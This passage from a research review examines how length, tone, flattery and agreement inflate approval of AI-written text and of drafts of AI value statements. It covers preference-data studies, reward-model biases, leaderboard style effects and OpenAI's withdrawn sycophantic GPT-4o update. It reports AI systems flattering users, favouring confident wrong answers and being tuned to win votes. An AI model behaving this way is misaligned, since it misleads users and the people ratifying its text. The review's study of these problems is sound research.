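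| Measure | Words (vague, detailed) | Reading grade (vague, detailed) | Support (vague, detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste disposal | 53, 53 | 7.7, 9.6 | 31%, 54% |
| School repairs | 53, 77 | 11.9, 16.7 | 30%, 54% |
| Traffic relief | 38, 70 | 12.3, 17.6 | 65%, 75% |
| Emergency services | 54, 56 | 24.0, 26.1 | 33%, 46% |

In every pair, the detailed version was harder to read and won more support. Length seems to have made little difference. Support rose by 23 and 13 points in the two pairs whose versions were nearly equal in length, and by 24 and 10 points in the two where the detailed version was much longer.

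The detailed versions differed from the vague ones in substance as well as wording. A district that promises to mend roofs and replace fire alarms commits itself to more than one that only announces a levy, and voters have good reason to prefer the firmer promise. Braidwood kept both waste measures at 53 words by explaining what the fee would pay for in the detailed version and writing more about who would have to pay it in the vague one.

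Added words inform people when they help with the decision, for example by explaining what a levy will buy. Details that people have to read but that don't help them choose, such as a resolution number or a list of amended statutes, tire them. The same sentence can have either effect, depending on whether it comes first on the ballot or twentieth. Researchers can tell which effect a longer version has by asking people afterwards what the measure would do. More people should answer correctly if the added words inform them, and more should skip the measure or answer incorrectly if the words tire them.

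Even informative detail can mislead if it is selective. Braidwood's added details described benefits and raised support, while the Texas line described a cost and lowered support. A system trained on approval could learn to be specific about what a value statement protects and vague about what it allows, without writing anything false.

The effect of length may also depend on the choice people face. A voter confused by a ballot measure can vote "no" and keep the present law, which feels safe. Someone reading a long explanation from an AI system has no such option, and may take the length as a sign of care. A ratifier who must accept or reject a single draft is in much the same position as the voter, so padding could count against the draft. But if the ratifier must choose between two drafts, rejecting one means accepting the other, and the longer one may look more thorough.

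### From policies to values

Most of these measures concerned taxes, loans and how government operates. Shulman and colleagues deliberately left out moral issues because they expected people to judge those by their existing values. By their definition, about 30 per cent of the statewide measures in 2018 were obscure enough for their results to apply. Burnett and Kogan's experiment suggests that wording can also affect votes on moral issues, but it covered only two measures.

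A value statement often combines both kinds of question. Most people already have a view on whether an AI system should keep its promises, but few have considered who should decide what counts as "serious harm", which is as obscure to them as bond financing. Wording would probably have little effect on their view of promise-keeping and much more on their view of the clause about harm, which may matter more in practice.

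The small effects in the eye-tracking study may also underestimate what a deliberate drafter could achieve, because they reflect ordinary differences between measures whose drafters mostly wrote one version and never tested it. The Texas line was a deliberate choice of words, and in November elections it lowered the passage rate for school bonds by more than 20 percentage points.

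## What human preference data from AI training show

AI developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a system to produce more answers like the ones people chose. These choices, and the systems trained on them, are the best record of what happens to surface features such as length and flattery when developers train a system for approval.

### How a small leaning grows

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual training in three stages. First, a language model learns to imitate good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

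The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The records don't include raters' reasons, so anything that raters reliably favour earns a higher score. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, the best fit gives the longer answer a lead of about 0.41.

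In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, strong optimization (β = 10) would then move a system from writing long and short answers equally often to writing long ones 98 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops short of this, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the system.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured this growth by introducing a bias themselves. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested whether the writer was black or white, and a woman or a man. Then they simulated sixty annotators who favoured some kinds of name. When two answers differed only in the name, the annotators picked the one that suggested a black writer about 67 per cent of the time. After training on their choices, a small language model used such names in 99 per cent of its signatures, up from 52 per cent.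 The training method used no separate reward model, but it rests on the same formula.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes can show how annotators' leanings differ from one another, but not the average leaning. If all sixty annotators like a feature equally, their votes look exactly as they would if the feature made answers better. So if nearly all ratifiers enjoy a compliment, no number of votes on flattering and plain drafts can show whether the compliment improves a value statement. Showing that requires other evidence, such as what people endorse once they know more.

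### Longer answers

Developers noticed early that systems wrote longer answers after this training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They grouped answers into narrow bands by length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared rewards before and after training within each band, where any gain could not come from greater length.

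Researchers also trained systems using a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. AI models standing in for human judges then compared the trained systems' answers with answers from before the training.

| Source of the preferences | Average tokens before and after normal training | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate after normal training | Win rate after length-only training |
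|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| AI-generated pairs (RLCD) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the dataset with human raters, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and a reward based only on length did about as well as the real one. Any preference the judges had for longer answers can't fully explain this. Picking the longest of eight ordinary answers to each question gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 per cent, while the system trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model kept the system from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to lengthen them with description.

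The raters chose longer answers only slightly more often, but the 
scores from the reward model fitted to their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the choice, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent. This is barely better than guessing, which suggests the model had learned little besides length.

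Averages can make a preference for longer answers look harmless. In the human choices examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *PIKA* (2025) reports that a reward model choosing among five answers picked the longest for 31 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Both papers call the effect of length modest. That is a fair description of the choices, but it doesn't show how much length would affect a system trained on them.

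### Style on the leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard gives each system a score using the same formula as a reward model. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, describes adding terms to the formula for differences in length and formatting, so that a system would no longer gain from writing more or using more headings.

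Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headings and bold type. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56 per cent of votes against an equally good rival. After adjustment for these effects, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th in the ranking and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

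LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, so removing the credit for length may also remove some credit for quality.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a later leaderboard, found the same preference for longer answers among different users. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20 per cent of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they associate a wait with careful thought, though slower answers may also have been better in ways the analysis did not account for.

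Developers have since tried to stop their reward models from favoring longer answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each wrong answer was paired with a right answer of similar length, then with a version of the right answer padded to nearly three times the length. An unbiased model would choose the right answer equally often in both cases. The oldest model chose it more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Yet on a broader collection of answers, one of these newer models still tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.27).

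Human votes still favour longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues used 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, annotators preferred it about 73 per cent of the time. Training on these votes made one model's answers 96 tokens longer, an increase of a third, and a larger model's 68 tokens longer. The annotators favoured formatted answers just as strongly, but training hardly changed how often either model used formatting. The strength of a preference in the votes is therefore a poor guide to how much training will amplify it.

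Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalizing length can make a system overconfident instead.

### Errors, doubt and enthusiasm

Raters can overlook factual errors in answers that read well. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than careless writing because spotting them takes outside knowledge.

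Fein and colleagues tested tone more directly, with reward models instead of people. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left others plain. All five models significantly preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, even though the hedge was appropriate. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent, because they often switched to a confident wrong answer.

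In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct and incorrect answers. A good reward model would favour high confidence only when the answer was right. The correlation between the confidence a model favoured and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for the worst. These results show what a system optimized against such a model would learn, but not how much of the bias against expressed doubt came from human raters, because developers train reward models on data from several sources.

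If a reward model penalizes hedges, a drafting system may also learn to delete "if possible" from the promise rule, which would change the commitment as well as the tone.

Voters also tend to prefer enthusiastic answers. In 2025 Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, had an AI model classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted its scores for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking.

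Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's organizers as saying that Meta had customized that version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. The comparison of tones is observational, so cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways. But the model's rank depended partly on style, as the theory of causal Goodhart would predict when a developer tunes a model to win votes.

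### Agreement with the user

The best-known early evidence on whether people prefer agreement comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who ran a regression on existing preference data. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Many researchers concluded that human feedback teaches systems to be sycophantic, though an answer may match a user's view because the view is correct, in which case it is reasonable to prefer it.

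Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge whether each claim a user made was valid, invalid, contested or something else. The grader also rated how far each answer agreed with the claim, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a test of 299 items, it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92 per cent of the time.

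The grading covered three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the answer they would have found more helpful if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena records people's votes on their own conversations. Community Alignment, which comes from a project designed to study differences in values, contains choices by annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Margin (points) |
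|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. The preference is real but weak, and it nearly disappears in the third dataset, whose annotators were thinking about values.

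The margins also depended on what the user had said.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people mostly favour agreement where it is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, where the largest margin in the table is for moral claims that the grader thought invalid. Those conversations are the closest to value statements. Whether a moral claim is invalid is open to dispute, but the margin for contested moral claims is nearly as large.

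One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters had made the claims themselves, while Community Alignment's annotators were taking part in a project about values. Ratifiers could resemble either group. Those who read a draft built from their own interview are defending a view, while those who review a draft for a whole organization may be more detached.

A reward model can learn even a modest preference. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each of their five reward models could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models favoured the wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

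Developers sometimes replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria, and those criteria can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked twenty admirable values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had an AI model write grading criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one model on criteria that emphasized it and another on criteria that emphasized its opposite. The models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately more often than those trained on the opposites, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 points after 250 and 3.0 points after 1,000. The effect was small but still growing when training ended. With twenty values picked at random, emphasizing the value sometimes increased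 inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

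OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

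OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and training had already pushed the model towards answers they liked. A project that drafts a value statement to win votes and then checks it with a pilot vote would repeat this mistake. The testers' unease was useful because it didn't depend on user approval.

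OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. The company also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user made it worse in some cases. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. A drafting system that has processed interviews with the people who will ratify its text has such a profile of each of them.

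### From chat answers to value statements

Most laboratory studies measure how people respond to a feature that an experimenter chose. Preference data and the systems trained on them also show which features emerge when a system is trained to win approval, and how strong those features become. Length, enthusiasm and agreement all emerged without anyone asking for them.

The sizes of these effects may be different for statements of values. Most prompts on Scale AI's platform are everyday questions, small talk and requests to write something. A person who asks for help with a cover letter wants a different kind of text from a person deciding which rule should govern an AI system. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style had different effects in web searches than in ordinary chat, so the organizers stopped applying the usual style correction to web searches.

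Researchers also rarely have a separate measure of quality to compare with the votes. Arena added one in July 2026, when it used AI search agents to check more than two million factual claims in answers that people had voted on. Systems that people preferred were only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls the two measures largely unrelated, so no one could have identified which systems got their facts right from votes alone. Accuracy is a narrow standard, though, since a system that refuses to say anything makes no errors.

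Arena's checkers can check factual claims, such as a president's age, but they skip opinions, such as whether the president is doing a good job. They would therefore skip every commitment in a value statement.

Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores also rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, a surface feature that human ratifiers might not notice. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. If a project screens drafts with a reward model, some drafts may reach the ratifiers because they sound like a familiar chatbot.

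A matched comparison would be easy to run on reward models. Researchers could write plain, long, confident and flattering versions of hundreds of rules like the one about promises, and compare the scores. They could include worse rules, such as the one that lets a company cancel any promise, to see how often good style makes a worse rule score higher than a better one. The results would show which way a drafting system would move if developers trained it on those scores, but not how people would vote.

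## Studies of AI-written moral and political statements

Language models can write moral arguments, political opinions and statements on behalf of groups, and several research teams have asked people to compare such texts with human-written ones. Of the evidence on surface features, these studies come closest to showing how people ratify a statement of values. But a person and an AI system seldom make the same points when they answer the same question, so a reader who prefers the AI system's text may like its style, its content or both.

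### Explaining why an act is wrong

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared moral explanations by GPT-4 and university students. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Some acts were harmful, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, while others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers paired a student answer that raters had scored highly with the first answer GPT-4 gave.

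Of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks. They read the pairs without knowing that a machine had written any of the responses. For each pair, they chose which response they agreed with more, which seemed more intelligent, and so on, or said they had no preference. The table shows how many more times per ten pairs they chose GPT-4's response than the student's.

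| Question | GPT-4's average lead (pairs out of ten) |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Agree with more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| Better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

If nobody had chosen "no preference", a lead of 2.1 would mean about six wins for GPT-4 and four for the students. Krügel and colleagues showed in an experiment that such ratings can be poor predictors of people's decisions.

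Aharoni and colleagues removed some differences in style by correcting the grammar of both sets of answers and cutting phrases such as "In my opinion". They also told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, because its first attempts were much longer than the students' answers. GPT-4's final answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. When participants later learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of them identified it more than half the time. Most said the answers differed in word choice and length.

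A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. The original design can't rule this out, but the answers also differed in content. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber took money from a hard-working person, although the case description mentions neither the victim's work nor whether the robber got any money. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's right to safety and autonomy. A reader could prefer GPT-4's answer because it sounds more educated or because it sticks closer to the case.

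GPT-4's lead was also larger for harmful acts than for breaches of convention. A general preference for its style would not predict this, unless the style suits serious subjects better. Researchers could test whether style explains the lead by having GPT-4 rewrite the students' reasons in its own style and its own reasons in the students' style. If style is the explanation, readers should prefer the versions in GPT-4's style, whoever supplied the reasons.

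Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that people rated GPT-4o's moral advice above that of a newspaper's ethicist, so students' bad writing is not the only reason AI systems do well in such comparisons. But the ethicist and the model each gave their own advice, so this comparison does not separate the effects of style and substance either.

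### Guessing who wrote it

Readers may also judge a text by who they think wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two models of the GPT-3.5 family. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, while others were dilemmas such as the runaway trolley and the bridge. Each answer was a yes or no with a reason. Another 153 people then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reason.

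Readers guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time for the older model and 71 per cent for the newer one. They agreed more with people's answers when a scenario had no moral stakes. In dilemmas that required harming someone directly, they agreed more with the models' answers, though the difference was statistically significant only for the newer model. That model was less willing than people to sacrifice someone in those dilemmas. Since half of the agreement score came from the verdict alone, readers may have liked the model's refusals more than its reasoning.

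People agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI system, regardless of who had actually written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but people may instead have attributed answers to AI because they disliked them.

Length, typos and first-person pronouns all predicted people's guesses about whether AI wrote a text. These cues also influenced agreement, according to the paper's abstract, but its introduction reports that they were not themselves associated with agreement and mattered through the guess. Either way, a typo might win approval by making a text look human. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), a preprint from the same project, describes instructions that made a model's answers look more human by shortening them and adding typos. A drafting system trained on the approval of people who distrust AI could therefore learn to write worse prose. Telling ratifiers who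 wrote the draft would remove that incentive, though a good draft might also lose some votes.

### How the Habermas Machine picks a statement

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, simulates an election to find a statement that pleases several people at once. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions, typically 32 according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. A second model, called a personalized reward model, reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.

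The system then combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the statements that do best. Its counting rule prevents near-identical drafts of a popular position from splitting the vote and losing. The members rank the statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft a second set, which the members also rank.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind language model, which the researchers trained further on data from earlier groups. If those groups liked a surface feature, the reward model could have learned to favour it. But candidates from the same drafting model probably have a similar tone, so differences in content would mostly decide the simulated election. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the election did more than any other part of the system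 to make the statements popular.

### Whether clearer statements represent a group better

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and earned a bonus for each statement that their group preferred to the system's. The groups preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time, and they also endorsed it more strongly and rated it higher for quality.

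The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had encouraged the mediators to write more. Length affected the rankings, the endorsements and the quality ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after an adjustment for length. That adjustment can't account for other differences in style, such as how smoothly the sentences read. It may also have removed part of a real advantage, since a longer statement has room for more people's views.

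The researchers then asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical. They also found them somewhat better at capturing the majority's view, though this advantage was about half as large as the one in clarity and informativeness. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

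Clarity can help a statement represent a group, because members can't tell whether a muddled statement includes their view. But people can also prefer a clear summary that leaves somebody out to a clumsy one that includes everyone. Researchers could tell these cases apart by giving outsiders only the statement and asking them to predict how the group would vote on related questions. If the machine's statements led to better predictions, their clarity would be conveying something about the group.

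Another of Tessler and colleagues' experiments separates substance from style better, because the same system wrote all the statements. After 245 people criticized their groups' first statements, they ranked new ones from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the criticisms. The groups preferred the statements from that version, even after an adjustment for length. A general difference in polish is unlikely to explain this preference, though members may have been pleased to recognize their own phrases.

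An analysis of the texts suggests that the positions changed as well as the phrasing. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors and measured where each statement stood between the two sides. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on whether anyone liked the statements.

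In two thirds of the discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. This may be because the AI expressed their view well or because it changed their view. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the AI's mediation, but did not change when people only read one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that statements leaning to one side pulled people in that direction. Even so, approval at the end of such a process partly reflects how the process changed participants' views.

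*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that if developers simply expand the procedure to larger groups and optimize for endorsement, they may get short, bland statements with little substance.

### Letting a machine state one's opinion

People should be better judges of a text about their own opinion than of one about a group's. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph for them, based on only the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion,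 but edited it only 23 per cent of the time.

In 63 per cent of cases (2,835 of 4,503), writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own for explaining their opinion to someone. They preferred their own in 16 per cent and had no preference in the rest. They said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better in 52 per cent of the cases where they preferred it, or about a third of all cases.

Writers preferred the AI paragraph more than half the time, whichever input the model had received. When the input was only a rating, such as 80 for a proposal, the model had no information about the writer's reasons. The writers had just written down those reasons, yet they usually chose a paragraph that might give different ones. Like the students who accepted Forer's astrology text, they may have recognized themselves in a description that would have suited many people.

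At the other extreme, the model received the writer's whole paragraph, with instructions to rewrite or improve it without changing its length. This comparison is much closer to a matched one, and most writers still preferred the AI version. Good prose therefore seems to win approval even when the opinion and most of the reasons come from the writer. But the match was imperfect, because the rewrites still changed how readers saw the writer, though only about half as much as paragraphs based on a rating alone.

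Röttger and colleagues measured these changes by having 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved. The comparison left out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph. The table shows how the AI paragraphs changed readers' impressions, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| The paragraph is informative | +23.4 |
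| The writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| The paragraph is clear | +9.5 |
| The writer is confident | +7.8 |
| The writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| The writer is angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and had higher incomes. On average, writers rated the acceptability of AI making their writing clearer at 81 out of 100. They rated making their political views seem more extreme at only 35, but they chose paragraphs that did so.

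Some of these changes may not be errors. People who write hesitantly may be surer of their opinions than they sound, and the gain in apparent confidence was much larger for writers who had seemed unconfident (18.3 points) than for those who had seemed confident (2.6). The writers' own ratings of their agreement could help settle this, because they measure each person's stance regardless of how well that person writes. Still, the AI paragraphs made writers seem more alike on most measures, which is a drawback in a text meant to show what a particular person thinks.

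In a second study with 669 writers, warning some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme made no reliable difference to how often they edited or chose AI paragraphs. Further studies found that readers trusted AI paragraphs more and changed their minds more after reading them. Both effects were stronger when the AI paragraph gave an impression more different from that of the writer's own paragraph. The polish that leads writers to approve of a text may therefore win readers' approval too.

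### Why writers accept suggestions

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about the effects of social media with an AI assistant. The assistant, based on GPT-3, completed their sentences whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed it to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. In the interviews, the writers watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

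Participants gave four main reasons for accepting a suggestion: they agreed with it, they admired the writing, accepting it took less effort than composing a sentence, and they saw it as a default they could change later. Only the first reason concerns content, and agreement often meant only that they found nothing to object to. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another thought the assistant's vocabulary made it sound like someone who had researched the subject.

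Few ratifiers will see a draft appear in the middle of their own sentences, and an assistant with a fixed opinion is an extreme case. But the interviews help explain how people can say that a text reflects their view when it contains points they would not have made. They check each sentence against their opinions and accept it if it doesn't conflict with any of them. This check can't reveal what the text leaves out. If a value statement says five agreeable things about honesty and nothing about privacy, someone who cares most about privacy may approve every line.

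Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, about a third of them without AI. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even excluding text they had accepted directly from the assistant. The people the researchers interviewed nevertheless felt in full control of what they wrote.

### When accuracy costs approval

Röttger and colleagues also tried to make the AI paragraphs more faithful. Telling a model to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help. They then used the readers' ratings to train two reward models, one to predict how the writer's stance would appear in an AI draft and the other to predict how it would appear in the writer's own words. The system produced several drafts and picked the one for which the two predictions were closest. This cut the exaggeration of writers' views by more than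 half, from 7.4 points to 3.4.

But when the drafts were more faithful, writers preferred the AI paragraph in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent. The lost exaggeration may not be the reason, because the selected drafts also made writers seem less clear, confident and knowledgeable than ordinary AI drafts did. Readers tended to see clear and confident writers as more extreme, so choosing drafts that seemed less extreme also removed some of the clarity and confidence that writers liked. A system trained on writers' choices would probably exaggerate their views.

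In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers. GPT-4.1 used transcripts of interviews with 90 Americans to predict how much each would support a policy. Students could revise their text and check the new prediction as often as they liked, and those whose policies won the most support earned a bonus. One group could listen to the interviewees explain their views, while the other saw only the distribution of predicted support.

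Both groups reached about 70 to 75 per cent predicted support, but the students who heard the explanations scored higher on the researchers' measure of statement quality, averaging 0.46 out of 1 compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Claude Opus 4.6 scored the statements, giving equal weight to how specific each one was, how well it justified its position, and whether it acknowledged other views.

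The second group's policies scored lower and won just as much support, but on the definition of quality used here, they may have been no worse. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about four fifths of the gap in scores came from acknowledging other views, and the two groups' policies were almost equally specific. A sentence such as "Some employers worry about higher costs" raises the score without changing the policy.

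One student who could not hear the explanations described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". Another, who could hear them, observed that "the less you say, it seems better". Both had found that changing the wording could raise the support GPT-4.1 predicted without improving the policy. But the interviewees never voted on the revised texts. Ravi and colleagues had checked GPT-4.1's predictions only against the interviewees' stated positions on two fixed policies, and found them 82 per cent accurate. The students may therefore have found a weakness in GPT-4.1 that people don't share. A project that screens its drafts with a model would have the same problem.

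### Rewriting a company's values

An older study, which didn't involve AI, tested the wording of value statements more directly. *The Deception Spiral* (Markowitz, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2020) showed people companies' values statements in versions that were more or less obfuscated, meaning hard to follow in a way that can hide the meaning. People judged the companies with clearer statements to be more moral. However, they were rating companies rather than deciding whether to adopt their values, and obscure wording can also leave readers unsure what a company has committed to.

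Markowitz and colleagues also analysed nearly 190 codes of conduct from large American manufacturers, and found more obfuscated language in the codes of companies with ethics infractions, so readers may have had good reason to be suspicious of it. Clear writing was some evidence of good conduct, at least while companies wrote their own codes. The findings need to be replicated independently, partly because journals have retracted other papers by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino.

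Researchers could also use AI systems to produce plain and polished versions of the same value statement for a better experiment. Nature Asia reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three language models rewrite thousands of texts by people. The rewrites varied 21 to 50 per cent less in complexity than the originals, yet in 87 per cent of cases the original and the rewrite scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. Researchers would still have to compare the commitments in each version by hand, because a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that none has changed.

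## Tests of ways to make approval track quality

A project that wants votes to reflect the quality of a value statement can change how ratifiers read it, how drafters write it, or how organizers score the votes. Researchers have tested all three kinds of change, though mostly on trivia, chatbots and ballot questions.

### Warnings

The easiest remedy to add is a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether one protects people from a sycophantic chatbot. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming chatbot like the one Cheng and colleagues used. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A stronger one said that the chatbot "may agree with and validate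 you even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and how inclined they felt to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these banners felt just as understood and cared for. They were also about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologize or make amends.

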